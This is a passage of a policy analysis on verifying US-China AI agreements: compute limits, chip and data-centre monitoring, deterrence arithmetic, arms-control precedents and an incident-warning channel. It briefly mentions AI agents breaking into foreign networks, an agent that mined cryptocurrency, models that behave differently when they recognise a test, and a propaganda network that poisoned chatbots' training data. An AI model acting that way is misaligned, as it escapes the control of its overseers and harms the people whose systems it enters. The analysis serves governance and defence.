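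The experiments tested ordinary citizens and were not about AI. The KPMG survey on AI's benefits and risks did not cover what either public thought the other country wanted. Pollsters could measure the misreading directly by asking AI researchers and officials in each country whether they would accept a joint limit, and what share of their counterparts they think would. If experts in either country are far more willing to accept one than their counterparts guess, negotiators could cite the result at home to argue for a limit.

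Chinese and American experts already compare views in private. Tsinghua University and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial "Track 2" talks on AI and security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terms, according to a June 2026 Tsinghua report. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for the official dialogue was a similar conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system.

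## Checking compliance without trust

A government can risk keeping an agreement with a rival it distrusts if it can catch cheating early, because it then needs less trust. How early it can catch a cheater depends on what the cheater has to build. A finished AI model is only a file, so most proposals for checking an AI agreement focus on the chips and data centres that companies need to train one.

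### A draft agreement with numbers in it

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group whose staff believe that superintelligence built with present methods could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but their draft is still useful because it quantifies what inspectors would have to find.

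The limits count operations, the single arithmetic steps that chips perform during training.

| Size of the training run | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |
| More than 10²² operations, but below those limits | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve |
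| Less than 10²² operations | No oversight |

These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict its abilities before training it.

Inspectors can use a limit on operations to work out how large a cluster of chips they have to find. Suppose each chip performs an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. A thousand such chips would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, and sixteen would take about five years. Scher and colleagues assume a faster, less precise number format, which cuts these times to about 12 days and two years.

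Scher and colleagues' draft would make each country declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and open it to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The difficulty is detecting mid-sized clusters. They think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about one with 1,000, which could finish a prohibited run within a month.

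### What inspectors could observe

| Evidence | Who would gather it | How ready it is | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Inspectors at factories; officials with sales records | Feasible soon for new chips | Chips already sold or smuggled |
| Location and power use of data centres | Satellite analysts, power companies, visiting inspectors | Ready for large sites | Small or well-hidden sites |
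| Amount and type of computation | Inspectors and instruments at declared sites | A few simple methods soon; most need years of research | Anything at undeclared sites |
| What staff know | Foreign interviewers; a protected line for whistleblowers | Ready, if both governments allow it | Small, loyal or frightened teams |
| Other signs of cheating | Each side's intelligence agencies | Already in use | Whatever the agencies cannot see, or cannot reveal |

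Chip production is the easiest to watch because so few companies are involved. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each good covered by nuclear export rules has six to 59 manufacturers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. But inspectors would also need access to China's growing chip industry, which Beijing is building partly to escape foreign control.

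Chips that have already left the factory are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for a hundred of the 29-day runs at once. Most of these chips are probably scattered among many owners, but a government would need only 1,000 of them for one secret cluster. An agreement would also have to specify which chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) deals only with specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could also break the rules with consumer graphics chips.

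Washington could try out some checks now, without an agreement, on the chips it lets companies export. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends this as a trial for later treaties. It rates live video tours of a data centre, which an auditor directs remotely, as relatively established, and audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer as novel. Such a trial would show whether the methods work on companies that want American chips, but it would be weaker evidence of whether they work on a rival state determined to cheat.

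Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, along with substations and power lines that satellites can photograph. A thousand need only 0.7 megawatts, which is as much as many ordinary factories use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also checking the records of companies that supply cooling and other specialised equipment, but predicts that all these methods would work poorly against a hidden site with good security.

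When a satellite photograph raises a suspicion, inspectors can visit the site to settle it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections as possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, fills the gaps between visits with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Cameras could likewise show that nobody had removed chips from a data centre, though not what the chips were doing.

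To find that out, inspectors could check a data centre's records of its computing jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which the operator logs every job and inspectors rerun a sample to see whether the results match. Inspectors then work out whether the unverified chip time would be enough for a prohibited run. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out such a run. At a site with 100,000 chips they would have to account for more than 99%, so the largest data centres are the hardest to clear, even though they are the easiest to find.

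A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. With current methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only answer users' questions. Inspectors could, for example, let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the building. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment. Slowing the connections would fail if researchers found ways to train models over slow connections, which some are trying to do for commercial reasons.

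Most of the other methods in their survey need years of research. One is a secure processor attached to each chip, which would record what the chip did and destroy it if anyone tampered with the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They argue that in the meantime, governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access.

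People are another source of evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial, so two governments could keep track of many of them. Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers from both countries, and whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. But a researcher's own government could have an official in the room, and few Chinese engineers would accuse their government in front of one.

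Whistleblowers could still make a large project risky. If 100 people work on a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 10%. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme before a defector exposed its scale.

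Finally, each government would keep using its own spies and satellites. The draft agreement would forbid each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding things from them, as several nuclear treaties did. Spies and satellites can reach places that inspectors cannot, but a government may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing a source. An accusation can then stay unresolved for a long time, as the dispute over China's alleged nuclear test in 2020 shows.

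The draft handles this problem badly. A government that suspects a secret site could ask for an inspection within 24 hours, but the agreement's executive council would have to consent unanimously. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

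### When cheating stops paying

Inspectors can deter cheating by catching enough breaches that a government expects to lose by it, even if they miss some. Suppose a government gains 3 if it cheats undetected and loses 5 if its rival catches it. If p is the chance of detection, its average gain from cheating is 3(1 − p) − 5p, or 3 − 8p. This is positive only when p is below 37.5%.

Several weak checks could together be more effective than any one of them. If satellites, sales records and whistleblowers each have an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret data centre, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is about 66% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

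The three checks are probably not independent, though, because a government that plans to cheat can prepare for all of them at once. The secrecy that keeps a project out of the sales records also tends to keep its staff quiet. Suppose half of all possible secret sites are poorly hidden and half are well hidden, and each check has a 55% chance of exposing a poorly hidden site and a 5% chance of exposing a well-hidden one. Each check would still expose 30% of sites on average, but all three together would expose only about 14% of the well-hidden sites, which are the kind a competent cheater would build.

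More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly implicated an honest country 10% of the time, at least one of three independent checks would do so about 27% of the time. A government that treated every alarm as proof would soon destroy the agreement, so governments would need some way to follow up on alarms.

The more a side could gain by cheating, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter it. If cheating gained 20 because the winner of the race could keep its lead, it would be worthwhile until the chance of detection reached 80%. The required chance also rises if the rival expects no response to some of the breaches that are detected. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish think tank, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If Beijing expected Washington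 to act on only half of the breaches it found, cheating would be worthwhile until the chance of detection reached 75%, which is more than even three independent checks provide. Washington did leave the INF Treaty over Russian cheating, but only after complaining for about six years.

### When inspectors learn too much

More intrusive inspections would raise the chance of detecting violations, but they can also help an enemy, who might use what it learns to attack or threaten. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A country has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage. If the rival needs to see more than the country can safely show, no deal is possible, even if both would be better off without the arms.

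Iraq is one of their main cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched for banned weapons in some of the places that protected Saddam Hussein. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how Washington would respond if he kept inspectors out.

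The trade-off looks severe for AI. An inspector who walks through a data centre learns where its power and cooling come from, which a saboteur would also want to know. The draft agreement would also require each country to hand over a register of its large clusters, with their locations, serial numbers and connections, and update it every 90 days. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a country breaks the rules. Their draft permits cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes, so generals in both countries would see the register as a target list.

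Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help arms control. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes that small satellites and AI could make agreements easier to monitor, but that the information they gather can also give the monitoring side a military advantage. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, identify two features that make a technology hard to control, and AI has both. Its military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors have to look closely, and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so close inspection reveals much more than compliance.

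Nuclear rivals also had a reason for restraint that AI rivals may lack. An essay on AI verification in the security publication War on the Rocks points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. Two countries that each hoped for a lasting monopoly on advanced AI would not share that acceptance.

### How the INF Treaty's inspectors worked

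The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles, dealt with the trade-off by limiting inspectors to narrow questions. For 13 years, each side could visit the other's former missile sites at short notice and station inspectors around the clock outside one of the other's factories. The Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets watched one at Magna in Utah.

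The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. The inspectors could weigh any departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory. They could therefore confirm that it was shipping no SS-20s, without learning how Soviet engineers built the SS-25.

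Both governments were nervous even about this. In 1987 the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at short notice, then backed away once Moscow showed interest, because American intelligence agencies and arms companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. In March 1990 Soviet officials moved missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans x-ray them, during an argument over how the scanner should work.

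An inspector outside a data centre could measure its electricity use, heat output and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think these measurements would give some clues but would not be enough, because a prohibited training run can look much like permitted work from outside. Missile factories were easier to monitor because inspectors only had to know what left the site.

Politics mattered as well as technique. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that rivals who expect each other to deceive sometimes risk an agreement with intensive verification when domestic change, such as a new leader, makes the other side harder to predict. The INF Treaty fits this argument, because Gorbachev had been in power for less than three years when he signed it. China has no change of leader in sight, but the United States will have a new president in January 2029.

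### AI checks that reveal less

Several AI proposals also try to verify only narrow facts. Slower connections would prevent large-scale training without anyone reading a company's code. Belfield describes a test in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with an undeclared job answers late, and the auditor learns nothing about the job itself. The reruns that Scher and Thiergart describe could take place in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, although nobody has built such a data centre.

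Each government would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in a chip made for the Chinese market, so Beijing is unlikely to accept an American device on every Chinese chip. Washington would be just as wary of a Chinese device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without relying on any processor that both sides must trust. Inspectors could check the operator's declarations against this record. The method would not reveal undeclared clusters.

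The draft agreement would allow more instruments and fewer foreign visitors at militarily sensitive sites. Neither army would accept much else, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it at a military site. These proposals therefore do most to reduce the conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets at commercial data centres, where that conflict was already mildest. No rival governments have tried any of these proposals on each other.

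### Counting computation instead of capability

The R Street Institute objects that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its abilities, and that a lawful research programme looks the same as an unlawful one. Dodge and Hochberg go further and claim, in the part of their article that Claude largely wrote, that chip-hours, model files, engineers and electricity cannot be inspected or capped. They are wrong about chip-hours, which cloud companies count to bill their customers.

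The number of computing operations used to train an AI model is a reasonable, if rough, measure of its capability, because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Earlier arms control agreements also used rough measures. Naval power had no unit, so negotiators in 1922 used battleship tonnage, which was easy to measure and roughly tracked naval power, although it left out the skill of the crew and the accuracy of the guns. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although the size of an explosion is only a rough guide to a warhead's military value.

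The more serious objection is that the measure becomes less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to the 16-chip cluster from the earlier example.

| Years of progress | Operations for what once took 10²⁴ | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
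| 0 | 10²⁴ | About 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | About 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | About 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | About 10 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | About 3 weeks |

After four years, a cluster too small to declare could do in three weeks what had once taken a thousand chips one month to do. Negotiators could keep lowering the limits, but to keep pace they would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold.

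The draft agreement would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, which is much harder to check. A few people with ordinary computers can work on an algorithm, and Scher and colleagues admit that small projects might escape notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that cheats with only a small secret data centre would still want to use large, monitored ones. It suggests using software to scan everything users and models write there for forbidden research. That might work, but it would expose every customer's private business, which brings back the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

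A limit on compute alone would thus gain the two countries a few years. They might gain somewhat more if a ban on large training runs slowed the research, since engineers need big clusters to test some of their ideas. Whether the extra time is worth the trouble depends on what the two countries would do with it.

Governments could also test a model's abilities directly, which would suit an agreement about biological weapons better than a limit on operations would. The inspecting side would have to make sure that the model being tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart describe hardware that could run the test in a sealed part of a chip and confirm that the two models match, without showing either side the other's secrets. They doubt that existing chips could keep out a determined government. Even a genuine test can miss an ability the testers did not know how to bring out.

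### The argument from unequal enforcement

Dodge and Hochberg expect a treaty to bind only the United States in practice. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other signatories knew about and did not punish. They add that inspections would mostly help a cheating side, which would learn about the honest side's technology while hiding its own.

They are right that people inside the United States are more likely to expose a breach than people inside China. Suppose the chance of such exposure is 60% in the United States and 20% in China. With the payoffs used above, cheating would no longer be worthwhile once that chance reached 37.5%, so the risk of domestic exposure would deter Washington but not Beijing.

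Foreign inspections can compensate for weaker enforcement in China. An independent check with about a 22% chance of catching a violation would raise China's total above 37.5%. If both countries had equal inspection rights, Washington would probably learn more, because American companies announce most of their large data centres and Chinese companies reveal less. Unequal enforcement is therefore a good argument against relying on Chinese courts or unverified promises, but a weaker one against an agreement that foreign inspectors can check. It also gives Beijing a reason to resist inspections.

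Congress could reduce the imbalance further by writing the American limits so that they lapse if the president finds that China has broken its own. It included a similar protection in the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. China could ask for the same right to refuse inspections, and each exception would make the agreement harder to check. The American limits would also lapse too late if China had cheated undetected for years, so Dodge and Hochberg's argument is strongest where detection is slow.

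### Promises that leave little to inspect

None of these methods helps much to verify what Washington and Beijing have discussed so far. The two governments can check that the incident channel works by sending test messages, as operators on the Washington-Moscow hotline did every hour. But neither government can know how many warnings the other has chosen not to send. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American network, Washington might discover it on its own months later, and would still have to guess when Beijing had known. Australia, a close American ally, didn't hear from OpenAI for about three months.

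Human control of weapons is even harder to verify. Whether a drone needs an operator's approval to attack can depend on a software setting, which a technician could change after the inspectors leave. An inspector could confirm that the drone had an approval button, but not that an officer would have time to think before pressing it in a war. Combat records might show whether officers had that time, but no army would give them to a likely enemy. The Lima promise about nuclear weapons is hard to verify too, because the procedures for ordering a launch are among each country's most closely guarded secrets.

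A government that sends honest warnings and gets none in return loses a little secrecy, but an army that waits for human approval while its opponent's machines do not could lose a battle. Officers on both sides therefore have more reason to doubt the promise to wait for human approval, and to prepare for the other side to break it.

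## Ordering the steps so that an agreement survives

Two governments that distrust each other can begin with a step so small that neither would lose much if the other cheated, and take a riskier one only after seeing how the small one went. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood turned this idea into a procedure he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

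### Osgood's procedure

GRIT starts without a negotiation. One government announces a modest conciliatory step, explains publicly that it is part of a deliberate policy of lowering tension, and invites the rival to respond in some way. The government then carries out the step on schedule, even if the rival has not replied. If the rival does something comparable, the government takes a larger step. If not, it keeps offering small ones for a while without increasing the risk. It keeps the means to retaliate throughout.

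Osgood's rules, reprinted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), also call for steps in different fields, such as science, trade and weapons. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Matthew Bunn explains that each step must be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed. As in Kydd's model, few steps are both safe and convincing when trust is very low.

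### Gestures that drew a reply and gestures that did not

The standard example began on 10 June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. Negotiators agreed on the Washington-Moscow hotline within ten days of Kennedy's announcement, and the test ban treaty followed that summer.

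It is doubtful that this was GRIT. Bunn says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, did not hear of GRIT until many years later and said that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The two leaders had also just been through the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States had recently finished a series of atmospheric tests, so it gave up little by halting further ones.

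The exchange had stalled by the autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied it at the time, pointed to West Germany's objections and the approaching American election. The Soviet Union had also begun to make its own offers, which Washington had to match or look insincere. A government that starts such an exchange can lose control of its pace.

Later unilateral steps had mixed results. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither side could inspect the other's withdrawals, and American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its share. In August 1985, by contrast, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

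*Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) reports an experiment in which 96 people played repeated rounds against a simulated opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds, and in the next block either continued that way or announced a conciliatory strategy and followed it, with some retaliation. Lindskold varied who moved first, because moving first leaves a player more exposed. His 1978 review of earlier experiments had found that people generally cooperated more with opponents who announced conciliatory moves and then made them. But players in such games have no colleagues who might call them naive, and the simulated opponent in the 1979 study always cooperated in the final rounds, which a real rival might not do.

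The evidence supports GRIT as a way to start an exchange between leaders who already want one. Washington could try it by sending Beijing a technical account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and asking for one in return. Beijing could reply with an account of the Alibaba-linked agent that mined cryptocurrency. Both incidents are already public, so neither side would give away much. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended this kind of "selective sharing" as a start, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

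### Designing the incident channel

The incident channel is a good first joint step because neither country has to slow its AI work to send a warning. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Karson and Koh made one of the more detailed proposals for it in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They want a voluntary line that carries technical facts and leaves accusations to other forums.

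A government can warn only of accidents it knows about, so companies need a legal duty to report them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points to two models, Article 73 of the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53. The California law gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fifteen days is far too long if an AI agent is loose in a foreign network, so a federal law and a Chinese regulation could both set a 24-hour deadline for any incident that might cross a border. Karson and Koh would open the channel before these rules are finished, because writing them could take years.

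The two governments also have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Karson and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. That might exclude an AI agent that quietly entered a Chinese company's network and did no visible damage, even though Beijing could mistake the intrusion for an attack. A better rule would also cover any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into the other country's systems.

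Such a rule would also suit each government's incentives. Suppose admitting an accident does a government 1 unit of harm through embarrassment, while hiding it does 5 units of harm if the rival finds out and suspects an attack. Hiding it is then worse if the chance of discovery is above 20%. Victims often discover intrusions into their networks, so the government responsible has some reason to report these honestly. It has much less reason to report an accident that never left the laboratory.

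Deciding what to exclude is harder. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested its rules on ten incidents. It excluded the Israeli army's AI targeting systems as military, but escalated the case of the Pravda network, more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence that planted propaganda in chatbots' training data. Karson and Koh would keep such clearly hostile state operations out of the channel, which would stop it from filling up with accusations. But in the first hours after an incident, nobody may know who is responsible, so staff should report what has happened and leave the question of blame for later.

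NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the American standards agency, separates three activities that the channel would have to combine. The details in this table are illustrative.

| Activity | When | What the two sides exchange | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Every month | Lessons from past incidents | Technical staff |
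| Notification | Within 24 hours of learning of an incident | Time, systems affected, whether the agent is still active, how to block it | Duty officers, day and night |
| Response | While harm is spreading | Live updates and requests for help | Senior officials, with technical staff |

Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

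Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, and that China's foreign ministry run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration. The State Department already operates a round-the-clock centre for exchanging nuclear notices with Moscow. It would be a better choice than Bessent's team, which Asia Society expects to be overstretched. The existing military phone line is too slow, because a caller has to give 48 hours' notice.

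Each side should be free to withhold a model's code and parameters, how it detected the incident, and details of unfixed software flaws in its own networks. But it should have to disclose whether the agent is still running and which internet addresses the agent is using, because the other side needs this information to stop the agent. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

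Drills would show whether any of this works. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) found that the capacity to respond to AI incidents often exists only on paper. The two sides could exchange daily test messages, hold two exercises a year, one of them unannounced, and record how long each side takes to give a useful answer.

The rule that the channel stays open in a crisis would be the hardest to enforce. China did not answer American calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Karson and Koh prefer civilian hosts because governments are quicker to cut military contacts. But China also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and crime in August 2022, so a civilian host offers limited protection. It would help more to let technicians acknowledge an alert without political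 clearance, and to list Taiwan in the agreement among the disputes that do not close the channel. Beijing could still close it, but would then be breaking an explicit commitment. Beijing also has less reason to fear this channel than a naval hotline, since a warning about a runaway AI agent would not make American patrols near China's coast safer.

### What kept the Incidents at Sea Agreement alive

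During the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the Walker, collided with two Soviet ships on successive days. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which bars captains from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks or shining searchlights at their bridges, and requires captains to signal their manoeuvres. The agreement does not limit how many ships either navy has or where they sail.

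Naval officers met every year to review complaints, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. After a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, the 1985 meeting was delayed by some months. The agreement also survived an incident in February 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

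The agreement lasted mainly because both navies wanted it. Their own sailors were at risk, and they gave up little by following the rules. The officers who met each year understood the subject and could discuss complaints privately, without trying to embarrass each other in public. A captain could see a breach at once, and his navy could raise it at the next meeting. The agreement also renews automatically every three years unless one side gives notice, so neither government had to defend it at home when relations were poor.

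An AI channel could copy the annual review, the privacy and the automatic renewal, but breaches would not be visible, because neither government can tell when the other has decided to withhold a warning.

The United States and China have had a naval arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, since 1998. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use it as their model for a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They think it shows that the two countries can sustain talks that are regular, narrow and useful to both. Its record is less encouraging, since Beijing cancelled its meetings, among other talks, in August 2022. The meetings later resumed, though, and resuming talks is easier when an arrangement already exists.

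### The next steps

After the channel, the two governments could move on to more demanding steps, but they should take each one only when the step before it has produced evidence, however long that takes. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that China is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy China would keep each of three promises 95% of the time. An untrustworthy China would keep an easy promise 90% of the time, a harder one 70% and the hardest 40%. If China keeps all three, the official's estimate rises to 51%, then 59%, then 77%. Most of the increase comes from the hardest promise, though the easy one also helps by training staff and setting up routines.

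| Step | What a cheat would gain | American hawks' likely objection | Chinese hawks' likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing methods | Clues about how to fool the rival's tests | They help China build better models | They let Washington set the standards |
| Joint work on misuse by third parties | Knowledge of what the rival can detect | Beijing tolerates useful hackers | Washington wants to restrict China's open models |
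| Declarations on human control | Faster weapons in a war | Nobody can check them | Vague wording will favour the stronger army |
| Notice of large training runs | A secret head start | It reveals American plans | It reveals how few chips China has |
| Checked limits | Possibly a lasting lead | China will hide data centres | They freeze China in second place |

**Shared testing methods.** Bessent already expects an exchange of this kind, The Straits Times reported. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested covering how to build a closed test environment that actually contains a model and how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, China Daily reported. Poorly contained Chinese agents would endanger American networks too, though American hawks have a point that a company that can contain its agents may feel free to build stronger ones. To limit what a cheat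 could learn, each side could share its methods but keep its test questions and results private. Chinese hawks would have less to fear if each country tested its own models and neither had to accept the other's verdicts.

**Joint work on misuse by third parties.** The two governments could warn each other about criminals or terrorists who use AI to attack hospitals or design pathogens. Xiao considers this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and proposes a list of protected infrastructure. Biological misuse is probably a better place to start than hacking, because both governments employ hackers but neither wants a terrorist to make a pathogen. American hawks who suspect Beijing of sheltering criminals could propose a few cases with public evidence and see whether Beijing acts on them. The Chinese objection about open models is harder to answer, since users can strip the safeguards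 from a model they can download. Washington could agree to discuss the misuse of such models without demanding that Chinese companies stop publishing them.

**Declarations on human control.** The understanding that Bessent announced after Shenzhen will mean little until the governments decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, as TechRadar noted. Each could begin by publishing its own rules. A Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and China could issue a comparable text. Officers could then compare how their rules would apply to specific cases, such as a drone that has lost contact with its operator, which would address some of the Chinese worry about vague wording. American hawks are right that nobody can check whether such rules are followed in wartime, so neither army should rely on the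 other to follow them, and neither government should treat a declaration as evidence of good faith.

**Notice of large training runs.** *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) takes this idea from a 1971 US-Soviet agreement that included warnings of planned missile launches. Scher and colleagues also include it early in their plan. A notice could give the start date and a broad range for the number of operations, and nothing about the model's design. That would address part of each side's worry about secrecy. Beijing accepted the principle in 2009, when China and Russia agreed to notify each other of missile launches. This is the first step at which a lie could be caught, because satellites can spot a large data centre whose owner has reported no training. But Washington would need a new law, because Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to report large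 runs in January 2025.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at the Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he replied, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. They could gather some of that data by first setting a cap well above any existing training run and practising inspections while little is at stake. Compliance with such a cap would prove almost nothing about intentions, but the inspections would show American hawks whether inspectors could find undeclared chips. A later, lower cap would have to be the same for both countries so that China could still catch up to it, and Beijing would probably want access to chips in return.

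### Protecting the agreement at home

If the trade truce collapses, the incident channel could collapse too, because the same officials negotiate both. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent's team kept chip controls out of the alert proposal it made in September. Four people who attended the 2024 Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and turned to chip controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues for excluding chip controls and Chinese access to American models from the talks altogether.

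Chinese officials can object that separating safety talks from chip controls lets Washington talk about safety while it tightens those controls. This objection is weak for an alert channel, which protects China whatever happens to its chip supply, but much stronger for a limit on training, because chips determine what each side would give up. The early steps should therefore have their own text and staff, outside the trade talks, and chips should be discussed only when the two sides negotiate limits.

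Technical staff who know their counterparts might help the arrangement outlast a change of government. Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva channel mainly on its being staffed by generalists. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks and that it did not seem very interested. If he is right, better staffing would not have been enough to save the channel. CAISI is also politically exposed, since the White House pushed out its new head after four days in April 2026. Dividing the work between career officials in two agencies would make it harder for one dismissal to stop it.

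Expiry dates should depend on the type of promise. The incident channel should renew automatically, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement does, because it could otherwise lapse during a dispute. A limit on training should expire after perhaps two years unless both governments renew it. Better algorithms will have made its numbers obsolete by then, and hawks may accept a limit more readily if it has an end date.

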